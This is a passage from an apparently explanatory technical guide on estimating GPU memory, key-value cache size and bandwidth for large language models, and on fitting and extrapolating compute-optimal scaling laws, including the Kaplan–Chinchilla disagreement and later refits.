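| Total | 199.5 GB |

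An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Rearranging one calculation in the expert layers saves 26 gigabytes with no overhead, storing some activations as 8-bit numbers saves 16, and selectively recomputing several operations saves 42. If those savings add up in full, 115 gigabytes remain, which is still too much for one H100. The engineers would also have to move data to the host computer's memory or use more chips.

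### Scaling up from a small run

Total memory per parameter is not constant, so multiplying up from a small model gives the wrong answer. With selective recomputation, the activations of L layers take 34sbhL bytes. Dividing by the 12Lh² parameters of a standard transformer gives

$$\frac{34\,s\,b\,h\,L}{12\,L\,h^2} \approx 2.8\,\frac{s\,b}{h}$$

bytes per parameter. A model twice as wide needs half as much activation memory per parameter for the same text.

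*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports 29.2 GiB for a 400-million-parameter model processing 16,384 tokens at once, nearly all of it activations. That is 78 bytes per parameter, or 5.5 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Calculating the parts separately gives 1.12 terabytes for weights, gradients and optimiser state and 0.37 terabytes for activations, a total of 1.49 terabytes, so the simple extrapolation is almost four times too high.

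The number of chips also grows in steps. A model that needs 79 gigabytes fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, but a slightly larger one needs two, along with software to split it and time for the chips to exchange results. The exchange takes longer when the model no longer fits in one server, because links between servers are slower. Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers with tensor parallelism and got less than 5% of the chips' peak speed.

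A model can need more memory on one chip than the chip has, even when the average across chips is within the limit. Hestness and colleagues planned to divide their large word model, which needed 126 gigabytes after some changes to its design, among four chips with 32 gigabytes each. The average was just under 32, but dividing the model by layers gave 60, 17, 17 and 32 gigabytes. The embedding table alone took nearly 60, so they had to split it as well.

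Extra memory can make training faster. NVIDIA moved some activations of a 235-billion-parameter model to the host computer's memory, so two chips no longer had to share each matrix, and throughput rose by 15%. A projection that assumes constant speed per chip will therefore be wrong wherever a change in size forces, or allows, a different way of dividing the model.

### The key-value cache

A model in use needs no gradients or optimiser state, so the 70-billion model takes 140 gigabytes with 16-bit weights. But it also needs a record of the conversation, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In every layer, attention turns each token into a *key*, which it uses for the comparison, and a *value*, which holds the information it passes on. Keys and values do not change once calculated, so the chips store them in a *key-value cache* instead of recalculating them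 for every new token. Its size in bytes is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens},$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 megabytes. A context of 131,072 tokens takes 43 gigabytes, and every conversation needs its own cache.

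This model has 64 attention heads but only 8 key-value heads because each group of eight attention heads shares one set of keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would be eight times larger, at 344 gigabytes. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore need very different amounts of memory to run.

Capacity again grows unevenly with the number of chips. Two 80-gigabyte chips hold the weights with 20 gigabytes to spare, too little for one full-length conversation. Four chips have room for four such conversations, and eight have room for eleven.

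### Capacity and bandwidth

*Capacity* is how much data a memory holds, and *bandwidth* is how quickly the chip can read and write that data. A model can fit in memory and still run slowly because the chip is waiting for data.

Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text, because the chips have to read all the weights for each new token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so four of them need at least 10.4 milliseconds to read 140 gigabytes of weights. A single short conversation can therefore get at most 96 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token would take only about 0.035 milliseconds at peak speed.

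Serving several conversations at once raises throughput because the chips read the weights once for all of them, but they still have to read each conversation's cache separately. One conversation of 131,072 tokens has the same total cache size as 64 conversations of 2,048 tokens, 43 gigabytes, so each step takes at least 13.7 milliseconds in both cases. A step produces one token for the long conversation and 64 for the short ones together, which works out to at most 73 tokens per second for the former and about 4,700 for the latter. A forecast of serving costs therefore needs the expected length of conversations as well as their number.

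In training, each read of the weights is used for thousands of tokens, so bandwidth is less often the limit. Hestness and colleagues estimated that one training step of their original large word model would move 41.5 terabytes of data. At 70% of their assumed chip's bandwidth of 898 gigabytes per second, this would take 66 seconds, while the arithmetic would take 115 seconds. The model needed more than eight times the chip's memory capacity, but the chip had enough bandwidth, at least before they allowed for repeated reads of the same data.

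### How accurate memory estimates are

Formulas for weights and optimiser state are exact, but peak memory also depends on how the software manages memory. PyTorch, the most common training framework, reserves memory in large blocks and keeps freed space for later use, so the order in which a program requests and frees memory affects the peak. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) gives an example in which the same data need 196 or 118 megabytes, depending on when the program frees one item. Free space can also end up in pieces too small to use. Rajbhandari and colleagues report extreme cases in which training ran out of memory with over 30% of it still free.

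Shi and colleagues built an estimator that runs the first three training steps on a CPU and simulates how a GPU would reserve memory for them. Across 5,209 runs with 25 models, its median error was about 4%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was off by 9%, compared with 52% for an estimator that only analyses the model's structure. Shi and colleagues' estimator works only for training on a single chip.

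Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, tested three other estimators on 40-gigabyte chips. One formula-based tool overestimated memory use for some models and underestimated it for others. A PyTorch tool that tracks data sizes without running the model consistently underestimated memory use, with a median error of 1.16 gigabytes and errors above 6.8 gigabytes in the worst 1% of runs. It gave no estimate for many transformers.

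In *LM-SimBench*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with measurements for training on several Huawei chips. Calculon, a simulator that works from formulas, rejected 7 of 20 setups that did fit, and in several cases it overestimated memory by 13–29 GiB on a 64 GiB chip. After the group adapted and calibrated it, its average errors were still 12.6–16%, even on the setups used for calibration. It nevertheless ranked the setups by memory almost perfectly, so such a tool is more useful for choosing how to divide a model across chips than for deciding whether a setup near the memory limit will fit.

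A memory model calibrated on one setup may not be accurate on another. In *DisaggKD* (2026), a fitted model came within 1.2 GiB of the measured peak for one arrangement of chips. For another arrangement, which had too few runs for calibration, the model predicted 59.9 GiB for a run that failed when it needed 75.7 GiB.

### Checking with a short run

Running a few steps of the real training program settles most of these uncertainties. The test should last at least three steps, because Adam creates its averages at the end of the first, so a single forward pass misses them. The engineer should record the peak on the fullest chip, since an average across chips can hide the one that will fail. *SignMuon* (2026) distinguishes memory the program has allocated to data from memory the framework has reserved. Reserved memory is usually higher, and a run can fail when it reaches the chip's limit.

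If the full cluster is not available, the engineer can reduce the number of layers and keep the width, context length and method of splitting the same. Suppose memory use on a chip peaks at 30 gigabytes with four layers and 46 with eight. Each layer then uses 4 gigabytes, and 14 are fixed. A plan that puts 20 layers on each chip needs 94 gigabytes, so it will not fit on an 80-gigabyte chip. Repeating the test with two batch sizes separates activations, which grow with the batch, from weights and optimiser state, which do not.

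Mixture-of-experts models need a longer test and more spare memory, because the router sometimes sends far more tokens than usual to one expert, and the chip holding that expert can run out of memory mid-run. For a deployed model, the test has to fill the cache with the longest conversations and the largest number of users planned, since answering a short question uses almost none of the cache.

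## Fitting a loss curve to small training runs

To predict the loss of a planned model, researchers usually train many smaller models and fit one formula to their results. The most widely used formula is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 language models at DeepMind:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

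L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, as before. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

Adding the terms implies that model size and data act independently, so that going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens reduces the loss of a small model by the same amount as that of a large one. The formula also treats every token as new, so it does not cover repeated data. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the predicted loss rises to infinity as N or D shrinks. A real model that has learned nothing gives every token the same probability, so with 32,000 possible tokens its loss is ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. The fit should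 therefore exclude runs in which the model has barely begun to learn.

### Preparing the runs

The first step is to fix the recipe (architecture, optimiser, data mixture and schedule), because the loss curve's five constants describe only one recipe. Bryant and Liu also count the method of choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, as part of the recipe. Fixing the recipe often means keeping a rule constant rather than a number. For example, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) made their models wider and deeper together in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, keeping the width between 32 and 64 times the number of layers.

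The next step is to choose model sizes and token budgets, usually spaced by a constant factor. Porian and colleagues used 16 models from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times the size of the one before. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Model size (N) and token count (D) have to vary separately. If every model received 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would always rise together, and their effects on the loss would be hard to separate in the fit.

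The forecaster also sets aside some of the largest runs, the *held-out scale*, to test the prediction. Lourie and colleagues fitted their curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked their choices at 67 to 134 million, and kept 268 million for the final test.

Each model then needs suitable hyperparameters, above all the learning rate and the batch size. Porian and colleagues searched for the best values on models of up to 108 million parameters, found that these followed power laws in N, and used those laws to set the values for the larger models. The search took 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ they spent on a basic set of scaling runs. (How much tuning is enough is a question for the next section.)

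During a run, the learning rate rises from near zero in a *warm-up* and then falls, often along a cosine curve, so that the final adjustments are small. This *decay* lowers the loss noticeably, so the loss halfway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run half as long. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. A forecaster who wants the loss at five token budgets therefore cannot read five points off one long run.

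Training each model separately for every budget roughly doubled the compute in Porian and colleagues' experiments. To use less compute, Bryant and Liu kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and, at several points, branched off a short run in which it decayed, so one long run gave final losses for several budgets. Decaying the learning rate cut the squared error of Lourie and colleagues' predictions at the held-out scale by 98%, while tuning for each budget separately cut it by 50%.

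### Two ways of fitting

The *equal-compute profile* is a method for finding the best model size at a given compute budget. With 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, 3 billion on 56 billion, or 10 billion on 17 billion. With one of the published sets of constants given below, the formula gives losses of 2.34, 2.31 and 2.36. The first model is too small, and the last is trained on too little text. The forecaster draws a parabola through such points, takes the model size at its lowest point as the best, and repeats this at other budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A straight line through the nine best sizes, on logarithmic axes, then shows how model size should grow with compute.

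The second method is a *parametric fit*, which estimates all five constants from all the runs at once. A program adjusts the constants to reduce the total error between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber error, which grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few bad runs do not dominate the fit. Because the program can settle on a poor solution, they ran it from 4,500 different starting combinations of constants and kept the best result.

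A profile depends less than the parametric fit on the formula being right, but it gives only the best size. The parametric fit predicts the loss for any combination of N and D, including those that nobody would choose on compute grounds alone. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, a 2026 study that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites, reports systematic biases in the parabolas fitted to profiles. One source of bias is that a parabola is always symmetrical, whereas the formula's valley is symmetrical only if α and β are equal.

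Running both methods on the same data is an easy check. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found very similar exponents from the two methods, even though the parametric formula fitted the measured losses poorly. Agreement on the split therefore does not guarantee that the predicted losses are right.

The last step is to predict the held-out runs without changing the constants. *Skaling* (2026) separates three tests: larger models, larger token budgets, and runs well beyond both, with up to 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens. A formula can predict one test well and another badly, because an error in α mainly affects predictions for larger models, while an error in β mainly affects predictions for larger token budgets.

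### The best split of a compute budget

Suppose a developer has C FLOP to spend. Since C = 6ND, a larger model leaves fewer tokens, D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

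At this point, making the model 1% larger saves exactly as much loss as the 1% of tokens it costs. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the *compute-optimal* split:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

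If α and β are equal, both powers are 1/2, and a hundredfold increase in compute should go into training a model ten times larger on ten times as many tokens. If β is smaller than α, adding data reduces the loss more slowly than adding parameters, so the number of tokens has to grow faster than the model to keep the two terms in balance.

Putting the split back into the loss formula shows what compute buys. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, so

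$$L_{\text{opt}} - E \;\propto\; C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

With α = β = 0.35 the power is −0.175, and halving the reducible loss takes about 52 times the compute.

### Why two studies disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues gave the first widely used answer in 2020, and it was very different. They concluded that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times the data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this guidance. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

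Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own formulas conflicted at large scale. At around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the loss they predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss their data curve allowed for so little data. They concluded that the laws had to break down at or before that point.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways the power of compute with which the best model size grows. They got 0.50 by finding the model with the lowest loss at each compute level across their training curves, 0.49 from equal-compute profiles and 0.46 from the parametric fit. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.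 Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser setup, so the balance of parameters and tokens does not explain the whole gap. But in a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, with the same shape of model on both sides, a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model predicted by Kaplan's law to be best.

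Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues on learning-rate decay. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate never decayed in their shorter runs, which made those runs look worse than they should have. Two studies in 2024 found that this had little effect on the estimated split of compute between model size and data, and that other factors were the main causes of the disagreement.

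Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from the embedding and output tables that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their parameter count. For Chinchilla-style models, Pearce and Song found

$$N_{\text{total}} \approx N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3},$$

where N excludes the tables. A model with 1 million parameters in its layers then has 5.7 million in total, and one with 1 billion has 1.05 billion. What looks like a thousandfold increase in size is really an increase of about 180 times. Pearce and Song put this relation into Hoffmann's loss formula and generated artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, from under a thousand to 1.6 billion parameters. The fitted power came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, although the formula behind the curves implies about 0.5. They then trained five real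 models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without them.

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result with more than 900 training runs and corrected one thing at a time. The table gives the fitted exponent for model size on two text datasets.

| Setup (each row keeps the corrections above it, except as noted) | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
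| Kaplan's method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Compute of the output table included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning rate decayed to fit each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, decay removed again | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The warm-up mattered because Kaplan and colleagues had used 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. This was as long as the whole run should have been for the smallest models. Those models needed extra tokens to get through the warm-up, so the best token count was too high at small budgets and seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The fixed batch of half a million tokens caused a similar problem, since small models finished after only a few hundred steps.

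The two studies differ on how much of the gap comes from counting. In Pearce and Song's analysis, counting alone raises the exponent from 0.5 to Kaplan's published 0.73, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments it accounts for less than half of the gap. This is partly because Porian and colleagues were explaining the 0.88 from Kaplan's raw measurements, before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73. Both studies end near 0.5. Porian and colleagues fitted their corrected law to budgets below 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. When they extended it to Chinchilla's budget, more than 20,000 times larger, the predicted model size was within 15% of Chinchilla's.

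All of these errors were worst in small models and would have faded in larger ones, where the tables are negligible and 1.6 billion tokens is a short warm-up. Errors confined to the small runs tilt the fitted line and so produce a large error at the target size, whereas an error that affects every run equally only shifts the line up or down. Kaplan's forecast of loss from compute was tilted in the same way. He and his colleagues reported an exponent of −0.057, while Hoffmann's formula implies one between −0.155 and −0.178. Pearce and Song recovered −0.066 to −0.069 from Hoffmann's formula by counting parameters as Kaplan did, using small models, and leaving out the irreducible loss.

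### Two fits of the same runs

Hoffmann's third method, the parametric fit, gave a power of 0.46 with a suspiciously narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the runs from a published plot, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They then repeated the fit without five outliers that had very few tokens per parameter.

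| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original fit was wrong because the program stopped too early. It averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough for the program to treat the search as finished. The same fault produced the narrow range, which would have needed around 600,000 training runs to justify. The refit gives an exponent of 0.51 with a standard error of about 0.02, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods.

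For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants predict

$$1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.921,$$

and the refit predicts

$$1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.$$

The totals differ by less than 3%, but their breakdowns differ more. Under the original constants, limited data adds far more to Chinchilla's loss than limited model size does, implying that its developers should have used a smaller model. Under the refit, the two contributions are nearly equal, as they should be when compute is split almost optimally between model size and data.

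Chinchilla's budget was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. The split formula gives these recommendations for that budget and for one 100 times larger:

| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Best split at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |
| Best split at 5.88 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 333 billion parameters, 29 trillion tokens | 774 billion parameters, 12.7 trillion tokens |
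| Tokens per parameter | 88 | 16 |
| Predicted loss at the larger budget | 1.803 | 1.886 |

At the larger budget, the two fits' estimates of the text a developer must collect and the memory the model needs differ by more than a factor of two. At 16 bytes per parameter, training takes 5.3 terabytes for the smaller model and 12.4 terabytes for the larger. The gap between the predicted losses also widens, from 0.053 to 0.083 nats. With still more compute, it would approach 0.124 nats, the difference between the two values of E.

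A wrong split raises the loss only slightly. If the refit is right and a developer follows the original constants anyway, the formula gives a loss of 1.889 instead of 1.886. That difference is almost invisible on a loss curve, but the best split could reach 1.889 with about 22% less compute, which saves a lot of money at this scale. Because the loss changes so little near the best split, small measurement errors move the estimated best size a long way. Besiroglu and colleagues find that their fit allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP and above.

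Copying constants from a paper can also cause errors. Hoffmann's paper rounds β to 0.28, and the more precise value, 0.2849, appears only in comments in the paper's source file. Using the rounded value raises the data term by 15% and the predicted loss by 0.02 nats at 1.4 trillion tokens.

### Current practice

Most teams still follow Hoffmann's procedure, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its main recommendation held up under various changes to the analysis. Researchers now more often report a test at a held-out scale. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the formula to particle-physics models trained on up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted the loss of five larger ones to within 0.7%, at up to 113 times the compute. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) extended equal-compute profiles to five times the largest fitted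 budget for text and was off by about 1%. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the curve at eight times the fitted compute.

These percentages make the forecast look better than it is, because most of the loss is irreducible and needs little predicting. In the Chinchilla example, 1% of the loss is 0.02 nats. According to the refit, that is 13% of the reducible loss, and a developer would have to double the compute to lower the loss by that much.

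The largest open set of runs comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*. They trained about 1,000 language models, which took 3 million hours on H100 chips, roughly 70% of what the 70-billion-parameter run in the section on compute would need. They found that data and model size do not act independently: the benefit of extra tokens depends on how large the model is. Their formula, Farseer, therefore replaces the constants B and β with quantities that change with N:

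$$L(N,D) = U(N) + B(N)\,D^{-\beta(N)}$$

In Farseer's fit, the exponent β(N) falls from about 0.46 at 100 million parameters to 0.31 at 1 billion. Hoffmann's formula uses one average value for all sizes, so it fits worse at both ends of the size range than near the middle. On runs outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann's formula.

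Farseer, however, has no separate term for irreducible loss. Its U(N) term combines irreducible loss with the effect of model size. In the fitted version, U(N) keeps falling towards zero as N grows, so at some size the formula's forecast loss must be too low.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) also found curvature that the standard formula misses. It fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a surface that allows the lines to bend. Bryant and Liu compared several formulas on five published sets of language-model runs, holding out roughly the tenth of each set that used the most compute. The standard formula was typically off by about 2% on the Chinchilla and Farseer data, but by 10% on runs from Porian and colleagues that used a Kaplan-style learning-rate schedule.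 The training recipe can thus affect accuracy more than the choice between good formulas does.

Farseer also implies that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, whereas in the Besiroglu refit it stays just under 20. Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use high ratios. This is weak evidence for a rising ratio, because smaller models are cheaper to run, which gives developers another reason to train them for a long time.

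For the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the refit predicts a loss of 1.930. The best split of the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 246 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens, would lower the predicted loss to 1.920. A 186-billion-parameter model could reach 1.930 with 42% less training compute, but it would need 2.7 times as much arithmetic as the 70-billion-parameter model to generate each token.

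## How far a fitted curve can be trusted beyond its data

If a system's reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, halving it takes 2^(1/0.05), or about a million, times the compute. If the power is −0.06, halving it takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times the compute. Small runs can barely distinguish the two curves because their predictions diverge by only about 4% over a 64-fold range of compute, yet the projected compute requirements differ tenfold. The same error in the exponent matters less when the curve is steeper. Changing the exponent from −0.30 to −0.31 lowers the factor only from 10.1 to 9.4.

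### How errors grow with distance

Lourie and colleagues calculate how a mistake in one small run affects a forecast. If the irreducible loss is known, fitting a power law means drawing a straight line through points on logarithmic axes. The height of that line at the target size is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weight of measurement j is

$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_\star-\bar u)(u_j-\bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)^2},$$

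where K is the number of model sizes, u_j the logarithm of the j-th size, ū the average of those logarithms and u⋆ the logarithm of the target size. The table applies the formula to fits at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The last column gives the typical error of the forecast if every measurement has an independent random error of 1%.

| Target size | Weight of 4M | Weight of 8M | Weight of 17M | Weight of 34M | Typical error |
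|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| 268 million | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1% |
| 34 billion | −3.2 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.2% |

These are errors in the reducible loss, and they grow again when the forecaster converts them into errors in estimated resource needs. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a 5% error in reducible loss becomes an error of a factor of 2.7 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. With an exponent of 0.175, the factor is 1.3.

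The smallest model's measured loss has a negative weight in the forecast for the large model. If that loss is too high, the fitted line slopes down more steeply and the forecast comes out too low. Poorly tuned small models therefore make a system look as if it scales better than it does.

### How much tuning the small runs need

To find out how much tuning is enough, Lourie and colleagues trained models on educational web text with random values for seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and warm-up length. They tried 826 to 934 configurations at each of the four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, 128 each at 67 and 134 million, and 64 at 268 million. They then fitted the loss formula to the best results from smaller searches and compared its predictions with the best losses found at the larger sizes.

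With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the points were still too scattered for a reliable fit. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only at 256. A law fitted to the full search had a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character at 268 million parameters, eight times the largest fitted size.

Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of finding at least one configuration that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. The 0.1-bit margin is more than 20 times the error of the final law.

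The number of settings that matter also falls with size. Near the best configuration, some combinations of hyperparameters change the loss a great deal and others hardly at all. Lourie and colleagues call the number of combinations that matter the *effective* number of hyperparameters, γ, and estimate that it drops to about one in their larger models. After M random tries, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). If 100 tries are enough when γ is 2, about 14 give the same gap when γ is 1, and 858 when it is 3. (This leaves out random variation between runs with identical settings.)

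Trying 256 configurations at each of the four small sizes takes about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run, if data grows in proportion to model size. Under that assumption, the large run uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 at 4 million. However, the figure of 256 comes from only one family of transformers, one dataset and one range of settings. Some methods of setting up a network are designed to keep the best hyperparameters constant as it grows, and Lourie and colleagues say these might change how sensitivity to hyperparameters falls with size.

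### When the irreducible loss is unknown

The weights above assume that the forecaster knows the irreducible loss. Usually it has to come from the same fit, and small runs say little about it. Here are two invented curves, with x as the model size in multiples of 4 million parameters:

$$L_1 = 0.6 + x^{-0.2}, \qquad L_2 = 0.8 + 0.8\,x^{-0.266}$$

| Model size | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.600 | 1.600 |
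| 8 million | 1.471 | 1.465 |
| 17 million | 1.358 | 1.353 |
| 34 million | 1.260 | 1.260 |
| 268 million | 1.035 | 1.065 |
| 34 billion | 0.765 | 0.873 |

Up to 34 million parameters, the curves differ by at most about 0.006, which is close to the typical error that Lourie and colleagues achieved with a very thorough search. But a developer who wants a loss of 0.8 needs about 13 billion parameters according to the first curve, and can never reach that loss according to the second.

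Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates, each from 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Far enough beyond the data, the predicted difference between two designs depends mostly on their irreducible losses, which are poorly estimated.

Lourie and colleagues tested extrapolation on an old question about where to put the transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them in a steady range. The original design placed them after each block's output is added back to its input (post-norm), and later designs placed them before the block's calculation (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is clearest in deep, expensive models. Lourie's team tried to recover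 that answer from models with 4 and 34 million parameters, and held out models with 134 million to check the extrapolation. The experiment cost about as much as a few billion-parameter runs.

Pre-norm had the lower fitted loss curve over the tested range, but the ranking beyond that range depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share the same irreducible loss. If each had its own, the curves crossed and post-norm eventually had the lower loss, whereas with a shared value pre-norm remained lower. Both versions of the fit predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the held-out results gave no clear reason to prefer either.

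There is a good argument for fitting both designs with the same irreducible loss, since it is supposed to measure how unpredictable the text is and both designs use the same text. The argument fails if one design cannot approach that limit however large it grows, for example because training becomes unstable. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm, mainly because it was better where they had data and much easier to tune. They tried four times as many configurations for post-norm at the two small sizes, and its curve was still less regular. Their choice agrees with the field's conclusion, but they already knew that conclusion, so the case is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

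### What could not be reproduced

Few published scaling laws give a reader enough information to check for these problems. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted what each one reported:

| Information reported | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the models were evaluated | 29 |
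| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured results or saved models | 17 |

In a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, most of those that reported how many data points they used had fitted their laws to fewer than 50, and one had used four. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Most did not report testing the law in any meaningful way, and the survey found no agreement on how far a law can be extrapolated.

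The group then fitted its own laws to three sets of runs: the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, those of Porian and colleagues, and new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. It could not get a sensible answer from the formula that Kaplan and colleagues had used for model size and data together. Whatever the group changed in the procedure, the optimal amount of training data came out as a single data point. The group attributed this partly to details missing from the 2020 paper.

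Hoffmann's formula behaved better, but the result depended on the constants from which the fitting program started. On the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, starting from Hoffmann's published constants gave back almost exactly the published law, but a full search from 4,500 starting points found a different law that fitted the runs better. A forecaster who starts from the expected answer may therefore get it back even when another law fits the data better.

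The choice of runs had a similar effect. When the group kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit gave a recommended ratio below 18 at budgets above 10²² FLOP. Keeping only runs with at least 22 gave a ratio above 22. Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters, or using one learning rate for all model sizes, also shifted the recommended ratio considerably.

Some of this seems to contradict Lourie and colleagues, who got good scaling laws from models with fewer than 34 million parameters and found that how parameters were counted hardly mattered. When Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer refitted Porian's runs for their survey, leaving embedding parameters out of the count N gave a substantially different law. But Lourie and colleagues mainly checked the predicted loss, while Li and colleagues looked mainly at the recommended split between parameters and data. Loss changes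 very little near the best split, so a fit can predict loss well and still recommend the wrong model size. Tuning may explain some of the disagreement too, since Li and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for their own models.

### Formulas with bends

Tuning every run perfectly does not fix a forecast that uses the wrong formula. A power law with a floor always falls as scale increases, but more and more slowly. Some measured curves instead start flat and then drop, and others show *double descent*, where error rises over a range of sizes before falling again.

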